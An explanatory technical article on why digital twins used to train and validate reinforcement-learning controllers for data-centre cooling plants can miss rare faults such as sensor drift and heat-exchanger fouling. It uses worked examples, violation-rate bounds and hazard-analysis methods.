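# Modelling rare faults in digital twins used to validate learned controllers

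## Background: learned controllers, digital twins and the plants they run

A learned controller is a control program whose rule for choosing actions comes from machine learning, usually reinforcement learning, instead of an engineer's instructions. Companies have begun to run industrial plants with such controllers, most visibly the cooling systems of data centres and large buildings, where the controller sets water temperatures, flows and fan speeds. Mistakes on a working plant are expensive, so developers often train or test the controller in a digital twin, which is a simulation matched to one particular plant and updated with measurements from it.

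Most of the time, the equipment is healthy and the weather is ordinary, and a digital twin fitted to records from those days reproduces those conditions. But sensors drift, heat exchangers clog, and a heatwave can use up all the spare cooling capacity at once. Running a controller in the twin tests it under these conditions only if someone has included them in the model.

### What a plant controller does

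The plant is the physical system being controlled, which here means pumps, pipes, heat exchangers, fans and their sensors. A controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target (the setpoint) and moves a valve or changes a pump's speed to bring the reading closer to the target.

Most cooling plants have several layers of controllers. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual arrangement for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). In the bottom layer, each proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller holds one quantity at its setpoint by responding to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A supervisory layer above picks the setpoints, traditionally using a list of if-then rules. The main alternative to these rules is model predictive control,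 in which a computer repeatedly simulates the near future with a model of the plant and carries out the first step of the best plan it finds.

Rule lists work, but they are hard to make efficient. The best combination of setpoints shifts with the weather, the heat load and the condition of the machines, and nobody can write a rule for every case. Reinforcement learning replaces the written rules with a policy, a function from the plant's current state to an action, which an algorithm improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

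$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, T is how far ahead the sum runs, and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) defines the state, action and reward for a real chiller plant. The state was a list of 50 sensor readings, updated every five minutes. Each action specified 12 settings, including the chilled-water temperature and the number of cooling towers in use. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy consumption over the five minutes.

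Such a reward does not account for safety, so the team added 59 limits on actions and 24 on future sensor readings. At each step the program generated about 100,000 permissible actions, and an ensemble of ten neural networks predicted each action's effect over the next 15 minutes on energy use and on the readings subject to limits. The program discarded any action whose predicted readings came too close to a limit or crossed it, using a margin that grew with the disagreement among the networks. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, though in 5% of steps it tried a promising but uncertain action to gather data. This scheme can guarantee that the limits on actions hold, but the limits on readings hold only as far as the predictions are right.

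The safety limits are also set on sensor readings. These readings are the controller's observation of the plant, which can differ from the plant's true state, or what the water and machines are actually doing. In a healthy plant the two nearly match, so it is easy to write a safety limit for one while meaning the other.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list four ways to add reinforcement learning to the control stack: it can tune a PID controller, replace it, work alongside model predictive control, or choose setpoints for the lower control loops. Luo and colleagues took the last approach. The lower loops kept running, and the building's management system could still check and alter an action before it reached the equipment.

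### What makes a simulation a digital twin

A digital twin models a particular existing cooling plant, whereas a simulation can also model a typical plant or one that nobody has built yet. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the definition by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which requires a virtual copy of an asset's structure, operating context and behaviour, with information flowing continuously in both directions between the two.

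Zhang and colleagues, from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, built such a model of a working data centre. They started from the layout of the hall, added physical models of the chillers, pumps, fans and cooling towers from manufacturers' specifications, and then calibrated the whole against historical measurements. Calibration means choosing the model's adjustable parameters θ so that its predictions ŷ fall as close as possible to the measurements y:

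$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert y_i - \hat{y}(x_i,\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

Here x_i stands for the inputs at record i, such as the load and the settings. Their framework continues the fitting as new data arrive. It also performs state estimation, which infers unmeasured temperatures and flows from the measured ones. After the initial calibration, the average errors on six key quantities ranged from 0.50% for the chilled-water return temperature to 2.89% for pump power.

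Small errors like these are good evidence about conditions that occur in the records, but much weaker evidence about other conditions. The formula fits the model to the sensor readings even when they are wrong, and a condition that never occurred in the N records has no influence on θ.

The way a digital twin is built can exclude faults, as in a model of the liquid cooling at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) describes the model, which was fitted to measurements taken every ten minutes through 2023. (The paper uses "digital twin" more loosely than the National Academies do, for a calibrated model that runs offline.) Before fitting, Jadhav and Liu removed sensor anomalies, maintenance shutdowns and physically inconsistent records, which left 47,186 data points, about nine-tenths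 of the ten-minute intervals in a year. They also gave each heat exchanger a fixed effectiveness, so the model cannot represent deposits building up. Both choices are reasonable for finding energy savings, which was their purpose, and the model's error on the three cooling subloops stayed below 2.7%. But an engineer who used the model to approve a controller would be testing the controller on a plant with clean exchangers and accurate sensors.

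### Training, validating and certifying

A twin can be used for training, validation and certification, which place different requirements on it. In training, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy while the controller runs through many episodes in the twin. An episode is one simulated run from a starting state to an end time. In validation, the developers freeze the policy, run it through more episodes and count violations, which are episodes in which the plant crosses a stated safety limit. Certification is a decision by someone with authority over the plant, perhaps its operator or an insurer, to accept those counts as grounds for letting the controller run the real plant within an operating envelope, which is a stated range of weather, load and equipment conditions.

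A flaw in a training twin tends to produce a worse controller, which a later test may still catch, whereas a flaw in a validation twin can hide a violation. Certification also requires the assumption that the twin and the plant behave alike in the conditions that matter, because it turns a count made in the twin into a claim about the plant. Researchers disagree about how closely a simulator must match its plant to support such a claim.

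Zhang and colleagues trained their controllers in their twin and evaluated them in the same twin. The better of their two strategies used 4.09% less energy than a conventional rule-based one, and both kept the air entering the servers between 18 °C and 27 °C throughout the evaluation. None of these results were measured in the live plant, and the paper lists broader trials in real data centres as future work. If an error in the twin made a risky action look safe during training, the policy may have learned to favour that action, and the evaluation would not reveal the risk because it contains the same error.

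The same framework also runs the twin during operation. Before an action reaches the equipment, the twin simulates its effects, the software replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and a human expert can review the result. This helps guard against a bad policy but gives less protection when a sensor is faulty, because the simulation starts from a state estimated from sensor data.

Operators have reasons to want evidence about learned controllers. Zhang and colleagues cite an Uptime Institute survey in which the share of respondents who said they trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

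### Controllers in service

There are relatively few published results from learned controllers running in live plants. Several works note this, including the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, which finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. The published cases also differ in how much they relied on simulation.

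Meta relied heavily on a physics-based simulator to train a cooling controller for its data centres. Many of these data centres cool their servers with outside air. Fans push the air through the building, and water sprays cool or humidify it when necessary. A learned policy chooses how much air to supply. To train it, Meta's engineers started from historical states of a data centre, tried different airflows in the simulator, and kept the state-action pairs with the best results as training data. They trained the policy offline because a controller that learned on the live building might overheat it. The policy has directly controlled the airflow setpoint in one pilot region since 2021. Meta reports average savings there of 20% in supply-fan energy and 4% in water, with temperatures always within specification.

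Meta's simulator is close to a digital twin. It contains a site's geometry, materials, equipment and control rules, but Meta does not describe updating it continuously from live measurements. In a separate account, Meta describes checking it against data from a severe winter storm in Texas in February 2021. Over 15 days, the simulated supply-air temperature differed from the measured one by an average of 0.5 °F (about 0.3 °C). This tested the simulator on extreme weather but not on broken equipment, and a simulator that models no component faults could pass the same test.

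Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, had no accurate simulator of their plants and instead trained their controller on data from the buildings, retraining it daily. They ran three-month trials at a university and at a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic, alternating daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The savings shrank when it was hot and the load was high. Luo and colleagues suggest this was probably because equipment near its maximum capacity leaves little to optimise. If the learned controller broke a limit by too much, or found no permissible action, the rule-based system took over again. A simpler controller that takes over in this way is called a fallback controller.

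A more recent trial also went without a simulator. Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged data, and ran it for 2,000 hours in a production data centre. They report energy savings of 14–21% and no violations of safety or operating constraints. Their paper, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, names the lack of reliable simulation environments as an obstacle in the field. The trial lasted about twelve weeks, which is long enough to measure savings but unlikely to include a failure that happens once in several years.

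The newest deployments are in liquid-cooled halls for AI hardware, and the evidence for them comes from the vendor, which makes it weaker than independent measurements. In March 2026, the cooling-software company Phaidra announced tests of a reinforcement-learning agent on production systems, including those of the cloud provider CoreWeave (Phaidra, 2026). The agent monitors the electrical power drawn by the server racks and adjusts the coolant before the heat registers as a temperature change. Phaidra claims that temperature overshoots during sudden load increases were 75–80% smaller than under well-tuned PID control. The announcement does not mention a digital twin, but Phaidra says elsewhere that it first trained its agents in digital twins of NVIDIA's DGX SuperPODs, a standard AI cluster design, before running them on a 100-megawatt cluster. It also describes using NVIDIA's Omniverse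 twin to train and evaluate agents.

Researchers without access to such a plant can work on a simulated one. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) turns Oak Ridge's digital twin of Frontier's cooling system into a public benchmark, where learned controllers set coolant temperatures, pump flows and individual valves. All of its results come from simulation.

### The example plant

The worked example from here on is a small cooling plant. Its numbers are round and don't describe a real installation, but its layout is common. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) describes the same principle in most of the company's newest AI data centres, where liquid absorbs heat at the servers, releases it in heat exchangers and returns to the servers.

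In the example, a server water loop carries 1,000 kW of heat to an exchanger, where a separate facility water loop takes it away towards the cooling towers and chillers. Frontier has 25 units that do this job, and together they handle 8 to 28 MW, so 1,000 kW is near the upper end of the load on one unit. The exchanger is counterflow, meaning the two streams run in opposite directions on either side of thin metal plates.

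| Quantity in the healthy plant | Value |
|---|---|
| Heat load | 1,000 kW |
| Heat capacity rate of each stream | 100 kW/K |
| UA of the clean exchanger | 400 kW/K |
| Server water, into and out of the exchanger | 41 °C → 31 °C |
| Facility water, into and out of the exchanger | 28.5 °C → 38.5 °C |
| Safety limit on server supply water | 33 °C |
| Alarm on server supply water | 33 °C |

A heat capacity rate of 100 kW/K means 100 kW changes the stream's temperature by 1 K, so 1,000 kW cools the server water by 10 K and warms the facility water by the same amount. UA is the exchanger's overall heat-transfer coefficient U multiplied by its surface area A, which gives the heat transferred per kelvin of temperature difference between the streams. Because the two streams have the same heat capacity rate, that difference is 1,000 / 400 = 2.5 K along the whole exchanger. For the server water to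 leave at 31 °C, the facility water must therefore enter at 28.5 °C.

The learned controller's only task is to hold the server supply water at 31 °C by choosing the temperature of the incoming facility water. A violation occurs when the true supply temperature exceeds 33 °C, 2 K above the target. The alarm has the same threshold but uses the sensor reading rather than the true temperature.

A fault is a sudden or gradual departure of a component from its intended behaviour, and many faults occur in sensors. Luo and colleagues found sensors that drifted over time, jumped, stuck at one value or reported physically impossible values. If the supply sensor in the example begins to read low, the controller raises the facility water temperature until the reading returns to 31 °C. The water reaching the servers is then too warm, and the alarm uses the same reading, so it may not sound even above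 33 °C. A learned controller may also build a sensor error into its strategy. In one of the trials, the limit at the shared supply pipe was 45 °F, but the chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher than the sensor on that pipe, and the controller learned to set the chillers to 47 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the sensor on the shared pipe was the accurate one.

Fouling develops more slowly, as mineral scale, biological film, dirt and corrosion products collect on heat-exchanger surfaces and obstruct the flow of heat. Luo and colleagues describe chillers losing capacity over months to years, then recovering it at once after cleaning. Liquid cooling has a similar problem with coolant contamination and corrosion. Schneider Electric and Veolia are preparing a commercial service to address it, according to Contractor's *Schneider Electric and Veolia Target Liquid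 Cooling Challenges in AI Data Centers*, though both companies have an interest in stressing the danger. In the example plant, a fouled exchanger passes less heat per kelvin, and the controller calls for colder facility water to compensate. The servers still receive water at 31 °C, so their side of the exchanger looks normal. The facility loop can supply the colder water in mild weather but may be unable to during a heatwave. If it can't, the supply temperature climbs towards the limit.

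## How faults missing from the twin cause distribution shift at deployment

Good results in a twin show only that the controller works under the conditions the twin produces. In service, the conditions depend on the real plant, its sensors and the weather, and any difference from the twin's conditions is a distribution shift. A fault missing from the twin causes such a shift even when the twin matches the healthy plant perfectly, because the faulty plant differs from the one the engineers modelled.

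### Three routes into unfamiliar conditions

Leaving out random noise, one step of a control loop needs three equations:

$$o_t = h(x_t),\qquad a_t = \pi(o_t),\qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, w_t).$$

Here x_t is the true state of the plant, o_t is the observation, a_t is the action, and w_t stands for outside inputs such as the weather and the heat load. The function h describes the sensors, and f describes how the plant responds. A twin has its own h, f and values for w, any of which can differ from reality.

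A sensor fault changes h. The water and the machines are unaffected when the fault begins, but the controller receives a wrong reading and acts on it.

Fouling changes f, as does a stuck valve. The readings are still correct, but the same action has a different effect. In the example plant, the temperature of the water going to the servers is the temperature of the incoming facility water plus the difference needed to push the heat through the exchanger:

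$$T_{\text{supply}} = T_{\text{facility}} + \frac{Q}{UA},$$

where Q is the heat load. If deposits cut UA from 400 to 250 kW/K, facility water at 28.5 °C leaves the servers with 32.5 °C, and the controller has to ask for 27 °C to get back to 31 °C.

The weather and the load both change w. If the load rises to 1,200 kW, the clean exchanger needs facility water at 28 °C. Nothing is broken, but the twin may have no record of such a load on a day when the cooling towers cannot make water that cold.

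Feedback counteracts fouling or a higher load as long as colder water is available, but when the supply sensor reads below the true value, feedback pushes the plant away from its target.

### How feedback carries an error into new states

Suppose the supply sensor in the example plant suddenly starts reading 1 K low, and the controller corrects half of the remaining error at each step.

| Moment | Supply reading | True supply | Facility water in | True return from servers |
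|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 31 °C | 31 °C | 28.5 °C | 41 °C |
| Fault begins | 30 °C | 31 °C | 28.5 °C | 41 °C |
| After one correction | 30.5 °C | 31.5 °C | 29 °C | 41.5 °C |
| Settled | 31 °C | 32 °C | 29.5 °C | 42 °C |

At first only the observation is wrong, but it leads the controller to take a wrong action. That action warms the plant, and the next observation comes from that warmer plant. By the last row of the table, the supply reading looks normal again, but every true temperature is 1 K higher than before.

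Many controllers read more than one sensor. If this one also reads the return temperature, it receives 42 °C and 31 °C, a difference of 11 K, which implies a load of 1,100 kW when the servers are producing 1,000 kW. If it also has a power meter, its inputs form a combination that a twin with accurate sensors never generates at a steady load, so the controller was not trained to respond to it.

A policy can behave quite arbitrarily in states it never met in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, a study by the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on a simplified model of a submarine reactor's cooling loop. The loop has two legs, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters that stand in for the reactor's heat. To see what the controller had learned, the team fitted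 a decision tree to its actions. The tree showed that the controller would turn on all the heaters when the two legs were at very different temperatures. The simulated physics never lets the temperatures drift that far apart, so training never penalised the choice. Montana and colleagues argue that the behaviour is not much of a concern for the same reason. Their argument depends on the real loop having the same physics as the model, and a fault in one of the two heat exchangers might well drive the temperatures apart.

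A slow fault can take the plant a long way while each individual step looks harmless. The longest simulated example comes from irrigation. Monroy, Paco and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Long-Term Autonomy*, trained a controller to keep soil moisture near an ideal value of 0.6 by choosing each hour between no water, a small pulse and a large pulse. They then froze the policy and ran it for nine simulated years, or 78,887 hourly steps, using weather records from Arequipa in Peru. Throughout the run the moisture sensor followed

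$$y(t) = x(t) + \eta(t) + \delta(t),$$

where x is the true moisture, η is random noise and δ is a drift that grew by 0.001 a day.

The controller worked well for about 500 days. Its performance collapsed between days 500 and 1,000, and afterwards it hardly watered at all. The sensor's drift explains the timing, because by day 600 the drift alone reaches 0.6, enough for the sensor to report ideal moisture in completely dry soil. Over the nine years, the controller used 156 units of water, while a second controller that kept working used 716. Judging the two by water consumption would make the failure look like a 78% saving, just as a cooling controller that stopped cooling would appear to save energy.

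The second controller received the digital twin's prediction of the moisture as an extra input. It earned 7.2 times as much reward (the paper's "722% higher" is an error) and roughly halved the typical error in moisture, from 0.48 to 0.22. This is weak evidence that twins solve the problem, because Monroy and colleagues assumed a perfect twin, so the extra input was the true moisture. The drift was also extreme. It grew linearly for nine years without recalibration and ended above 3, against a target moisture of 0.6, so a simple check for impossible readings would have caught it. The paper describes the drift in training as near zero but lists the same daily rate for training and testing, so the main difference between them is how long the drift accumulated. The whole experiment was simulated. Drift is not always this damaging, and it hardly mattered in a building study discussed under sensor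 failures.

### The part of the violation rate that the twin cannot show

The plant's overall violation rate is an average over conditions. Let c stand for a condition, such as "healthy equipment, mild weather" or "supply sensor drifting", let p(c) be the share of operating hours in which it holds, and let v(c) be the probability of a violation in such an hour. Then

$$V_{\text{plant}} = \sum_{c} p(c)\,v(c) = \underbrace{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{twin}} p(c)\,v(c)}_{\text{can be estimated}} + \underbrace{\sum_{c\,\notin\,\text{twin}} p(c)\,v(c)}_{\text{missing}}.$$

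Suppose the faults missing from the twin are present in 2% of hours, and the plant violates its limit in 40% of those hours. These faults add 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points, to the plant's violation rate, which is about 70 hours a year. If 0.1% of hour-long episodes in the twin end in a violation, and that rate is exactly right for healthy conditions, the plant's true rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.8%, or about 0.9%, nine times the rate in the twin.

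Running a million simulated episodes instead of a thousand makes the estimate of the 0.1% more precise but doesn't change the 0.8 points.

Reweighting doesn't help either, although it can repair a related problem. If the twin contains a condition but produces it too rarely or too often, with probability q(c) instead of p(c), an analyst can multiply each result by p(c)/q(c) and recover the right average. Importance sampling, a method for estimating rare failures, relies on this. But the corrected average is

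$$\sum_{c:\,q(c)>0} q(c)\,\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}\,v(c) = \sum_{c:\,q(c)>0} p(c)\,v(c),$$

and any condition with q(c) = 0 has dropped out of the sum. There is no episode to multiply, however large the weight. An engineer who knows that sensors drift 2% of the time has a value for p(c) but still has no value for v(c), and only a simulation or a real plant with a drifting sensor can supply one.

The same requirement applies to data from the real plant. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, estimate how a new controller would perform by reweighting records of the old one. The old controller must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. Because the records come from the real system, a poor simulator cannot invalidate the safety guarantee and only makes the test need more data, which is an advantage over testing in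 a twin. However, the guarantee assumes that the system's dynamics stay fixed, which is false if an exchanger fouls after the records end. Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics to future work.

Stunt driving provides an example of how far a success rate can fall when the mix of conditions changes. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180° and drives on forwards. Its developers had tuned it on dry asphalt from a single starting state, where it had a success rate of 90.11%. The new test comprised 1,152 trials in a driving simulator, covering every combination of

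- four kinds of weather,
- four waiting times before the manoeuvre,
- twelve pairs of the speed and heading thresholds at which the controller switches from one phase of the turn to the next, and
- two settings that should make no difference (the time of day and how long the run continued afterwards).

A trial passed if the car turned to within 10° of 180° and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. Only 215 trials (18.7%) met the angle requirement, and 195 (16.9%) met both.

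The starting state had the largest effect among the physical conditions. Every trial failed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. With longer waits, between 17.0% and 27.1% of trials passed. In fog, 4.9% of trials passed, compared with 20.1% in clear weather, but the fog trials also began with the car already rolling, so the effect of fog can't be separated from that of the rolling start.

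The 16.9% pass rate does not predict how often the car would succeed on real roads, because the grid gives every condition the same p(c) in the formula above. Leaving out the half-second wait, which may be partly an artefact of the simulator, raises the pass rate to 195 out of 864, or 22.6%. The grid also varied the controller's own switching thresholds, and six of the twelve threshold pairs never passed. With the best pair, 56.2% of trials passed, or 75% without the half-second wait. So a good part of the fall from 90%, but not all of it, comes from detuning the controller and from one difficult starting state.

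There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying the result to cooling plants. Chandra Shekar and colleagues left sensor and actuator faults out of the test, so it covers only changes in the surroundings and the starting state. The simulator was also inaccurate. When the team compared it with two J-turns by a real car, its peak sideways accelerations were 3.5 to 11 times the measured ones, and its body roll was only about a tenth of the real car's.

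### How the gap grows with the number of steps

The sum over conditions treats each condition as either present in the twin or absent. A twin can also be slightly wrong everywhere, for instance if it assumes an exchanger a little cleaner than the real one. The usual measure of this kind of error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event:

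$$D_{\text{TV}}(P,Q) = \max_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac12\sum_{s}|P(s)-Q(s)|.$$

Let P and Q be the probability distributions over whole episodes in the plant and in the twin. The total variation distance D_TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. A violation is one such event, so the violation rates in the plant and the twin can differ by at most D_TV(P, Q). In the case where the omitted faults occur 2% of the time, the distance is at most 0.02, so the rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. The actual difference was 0.8 percentage points, because only 40% of the faulty hours ended in a violation.

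Nobody can measure the distance between whole episodes directly, so the standard approach builds it up from single steps. Researchers call the result the simulation lemma. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) first bounds the difference in a policy's results by the distance between the two sets of trajectories, then splits that distance into errors at each step.

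Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the sharpest version. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the plant's next state and the twin's next state, starting from the same state under the same controller. (Lobel and Parr use ε for twice this quantity.) After one step, the two models still share at least 1 − δ of their probability. At the next step they keep at least 1 − δ of what they shared, and so on, so that after T steps they share at least (1 − δ)^T. To apply this to violations, add to the state a marker that stays on once the plant has crossed its limit. For a plant and a twin that start in the same state,

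$$|V_{\text{plant}} - V_{\text{twin}}| \;\le\; 1-(1-\delta)^{T} \;\le\; T\delta .$$

If δ = 0.001 and there is one step every five minutes, the violation rates could differ by up to 25 percentage points after a day (288 steps) and up to 87 after a week. The simpler bound Tδ gives 29 points for the day and more than 200 for the week, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100 points.

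The bound on total time spent above the limit grows faster still, because an early error can affect every later step. The older form of the lemma allows an error of up to δT(T − 1)/2 steps. With the same δ, this is 41 steps over one day and 166 over two, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the possible error. Lobel and Parr's version gives 38 and 138 steps.

These figures are worst cases, and a real controller that keeps returning the plant to its setpoint will often do far better. For omitted faults, though, the worst case is realistic. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound can hold in general by constructing two systems, one that stays in a good state forever and one that has a small chance at every step of permanently entering a bad state. The first resembles a twin that omits a particular permanent fault, and the second resembles a plant that can develop it. *Theoretical Foundations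 and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites this result and concludes that improvement has to come from the way the simulator learns, because a better analysis of the same simulator will not provide it.

In principle, a developer can allow for the gap by training the controller to a stricter limit than the real one. Tangri and Calliess show how large this margin must be. If the cost at each step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total cost is at most 100. An average one-step distance of 0.001 then already requires a margin of about 10.

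Estimating δ is hard because it requires measurements from the plant under the conditions in question, and for an omitted fault there usually aren't any. Total variation also doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. If the twin predicts 31.0 °C with near certainty and the fouled plant delivers 31.5 °C with near certainty, the distance is almost 1, just as it would be if the plant delivered 40 °C. The bound then guarantees only that the violation rates differ by no more than 100 percentage points.

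Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, accounts for how far apart the predictions are. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure and reports tests on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. The controllers had learned in simulators with randomly varied physical properties, a technique called domain randomisation. They met their safety limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin on the hardware. These failures occurred without anyone deliberately introducing a fault, though the tests were small, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot.

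The remedy proposed by As and colleagues adds a training penalty wherever the randomised simulators disagree about the next state, and with it both machines stayed within their limits. The penalty uses this disagreement as a proxy for the unknown gap between simulation and reality, and it works best when reality is close to the simulated versions. This is a serious weakness when the simulators omit a fault. Twenty simulated cooling plants with slightly different pumps and pipes may agree closely about the next temperature, but if none of them includes a drifting sensor, they will all be wrong when a real sensor drifts.

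### Why optimisation can make it worse

Training steers a learned controller towards the twin's omissions, because it compares many ways of running the plant and keeps those that score best in the twin. If the twin leaves out the fault that a precaution guards against, dropping the precaution improves the score.

In their cooling trials, Luo and colleagues rewarded the controller only for energy savings and relied on separate limits for safety. The controller therefore gained nothing by staying further inside a limit than required.

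In the example plant, the target of 31 °C is 2 K below the limit of 33 °C. Suppose the controller can now also choose the target, and warmer facility water saves chiller energy. In a twin with healthy equipment, the supply temperature might never stray more than 0.3 K from the target. A target of 32.5 °C then causes no violations in any episode and lowers the energy bill, so the controller will move towards it. The table shows how large each disturbance, acting alone, must be to raise the true supply temperature to 33 °C.

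| Disturbance | Target 31 °C | Target 32.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Supply sensor reads low | by 2 K | by 0.5 K |
| Exchanger loses UA, facility water gets no colder | 44% | 17% |
| Heat load rises, facility water gets no colder | by 80% | by 20% |

No one had written down that the extra 1.5 K was there to absorb faults, and that margin had no use in the twin. The old rule-based controller may have kept it only because an engineer once picked a cautious number.

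A similar effect appears in the reactor study, where Montana and colleagues rewarded their controller for the number of heaters switched on and penalised it for reaching the temperature limit. They compared a version trained with random input errors with one trained on errors chosen to make the best action as uncertain as possible. The second version kept more heaters on near the limit and ran closer to it without going over. It earned a higher reward, but it had less room for kinds of error that were not included in training.

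Optimisation also undermines earlier checks of the twin. The gap that Tangri and Calliess calculate is an average over the states that a particular policy visits, and a new policy visits different states. A twin that engineers have checked against years of records from a cautious controller has passed its test at 31 °C, but it may be less accurate at 32.5 °C, where the new controller would operate.

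### When a policy copes with a fault it has not met

A controller can respond well to a fault that its twin omitted, as it did in one case in the reactor study. The scenario is a submarine reactor that has lost its coolant pump and depends on natural circulation, the flow caused by warm water rising and cool water sinking. The controller switches the eight heaters on and off. Its inputs are the vessel's tilt and the current and two previous temperatures of each leg. Each training episode began at a random temperature and tilt.

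The team then ran one long simulation. At step 450 they tilted the vessel from 0° to 35°, which warmed one leg, and the controller turned some heaters off. At step 580 they injected a heat-exchanger fault that reduced cooling capacity, and the controller turned off more heaters.

This fault probably resembled conditions the controller could already handle. The temperature sensors were working and showed the fault as a rise in temperature, and the right response was to reduce the heat, as it was for a tilted vessel or a hot start. The controller could therefore respond correctly without identifying a broken exchanger. Similarly, a cooling plant controller that has learned to request colder water when the supply warms up might have no difficulty with a moderately fouled exchanger.

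A different fault can require a different response. The familiar response is wrong if a sensor reads low, and if the exchanger is badly fouled during a heatwave, it is right but the cold water has run out. The reactor's controller could also cut the heat at its source, whereas the controller in the example plant cannot change how much heat the servers produce. The evidence is a single simulated run of a simplified model with one injected fault, which is far too little to estimate a failure rate even for that fault.

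Montana and colleagues tested wrong readings separately, by adding errors to the controller's temperature inputs. During training they used errors of 1 K, chosen at each step to confuse the controller as much as possible. In tests with errors of 4 K, the controller still kept the temperature below the limit after the initial transient. Larger errors pushed the temperature over the limit, but performance fell more slowly than for a controller trained without added errors.

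Tolerating errors of four times the training level is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the controller could handle a sensor that reads 4 K low. The test errors were designed to push the controller towards states in which its best action was unclear, and they could change from step to step, whereas a drifting sensor is wrong in the same direction for weeks. If the controller holds the reading just under the limit and the sensor reads 4 K low, the true temperature is almost 4 K over the limit.

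## Deciding which faults and extreme conditions the twin must include

A controller may cope with a fault it has never encountered, but its developers can't know this without testing it on that fault. Even a small cooling plant can fail in hundreds of ways, so they have to choose which faults to model. They can collect candidates by hazard analysis, compare them with records from real plants, and then switch on each fault in the twin (fault injection) to see whether it matters. They add the ones that matter to the fault list, the documented set of faults and extreme conditions that the twin must reproduce.

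### Hazard analysis of the example plant

Three established methods of hazard analysis are useful here, and they differ mainly in where they start.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. A team lists the ways each one can fail, traces each failure's effect on the plant and asks how anyone would notice it. In the example plant, this exposes the fault in which the supply sensor reads low, which nobody would notice because the alarm uses the same sensor. FMEA is good at finding weak points like this one, but it is weaker on accidents that need two failures at once, and it can miss cases where the plant overheats even though every part works.

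A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the process. For each pipe, the team combines a quantity such as flow or temperature with guide words such as "no", "less", "more" and "reverse", and then looks for causes. Less flow in the facility loop could come from a worn pump, a blocked strainer or a half-closed valve. Reverse flow could occur if one of two parallel pumps stops and its check valve fails to close. More heat from the servers can occur without any broken part.

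System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the control actions. As *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the team states which losses it wants to prevent, draws the control loop, identifies unsafe control actions, works out why each might occur and derives safety requirements. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can be unsafe. The example plant's controller has only one action, choosing the facility water temperature, but all six apply to it.

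| The action is | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No request for colder water as the load rises | Supply sensor frozen at 31 °C |
| Incorrect | Request for warmer water when the supply is already warm | Supply sensor reads low |
| Mistimed | Colder water arrives after the servers have heated up | Delayed network messages |
| Out of sequence | Request for colder water before the standby chiller has started | Wrong start-up order in the control software |
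| Prolonged | The night's warm setting continues into a hot afternoon | Frozen weather feed |
| Stopped early | Return to warmer water while the load is still high | Power meter drops out |

Several of these causes are in software or communications, where a survey of pumps and pipes would not find them.

An engineer can read the rules of a rule-based controller to find what would trigger each unsafe action. A neural network has no such rules, so Senczyszyn and colleagues replace this step with experiments. Their method is to split the controller's job into phases and disturb the sensors, actuators and surroundings in each one. They demonstrated it on a simulated delivery drone flying around a tree. The drone succeeded every time in still air, in 95% of flights at a wind speed of 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. They therefore limited its approved conditions to winds of up to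 4.5 m/s. With about 20 flights per condition, the percentages are rough, but they are enough to justify including wind in the twin. The published tests cover only wind and obstacles, although the method also calls for sensor and actuator faults. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every route to a loss, and the same is true of FMEA and HAZOP.

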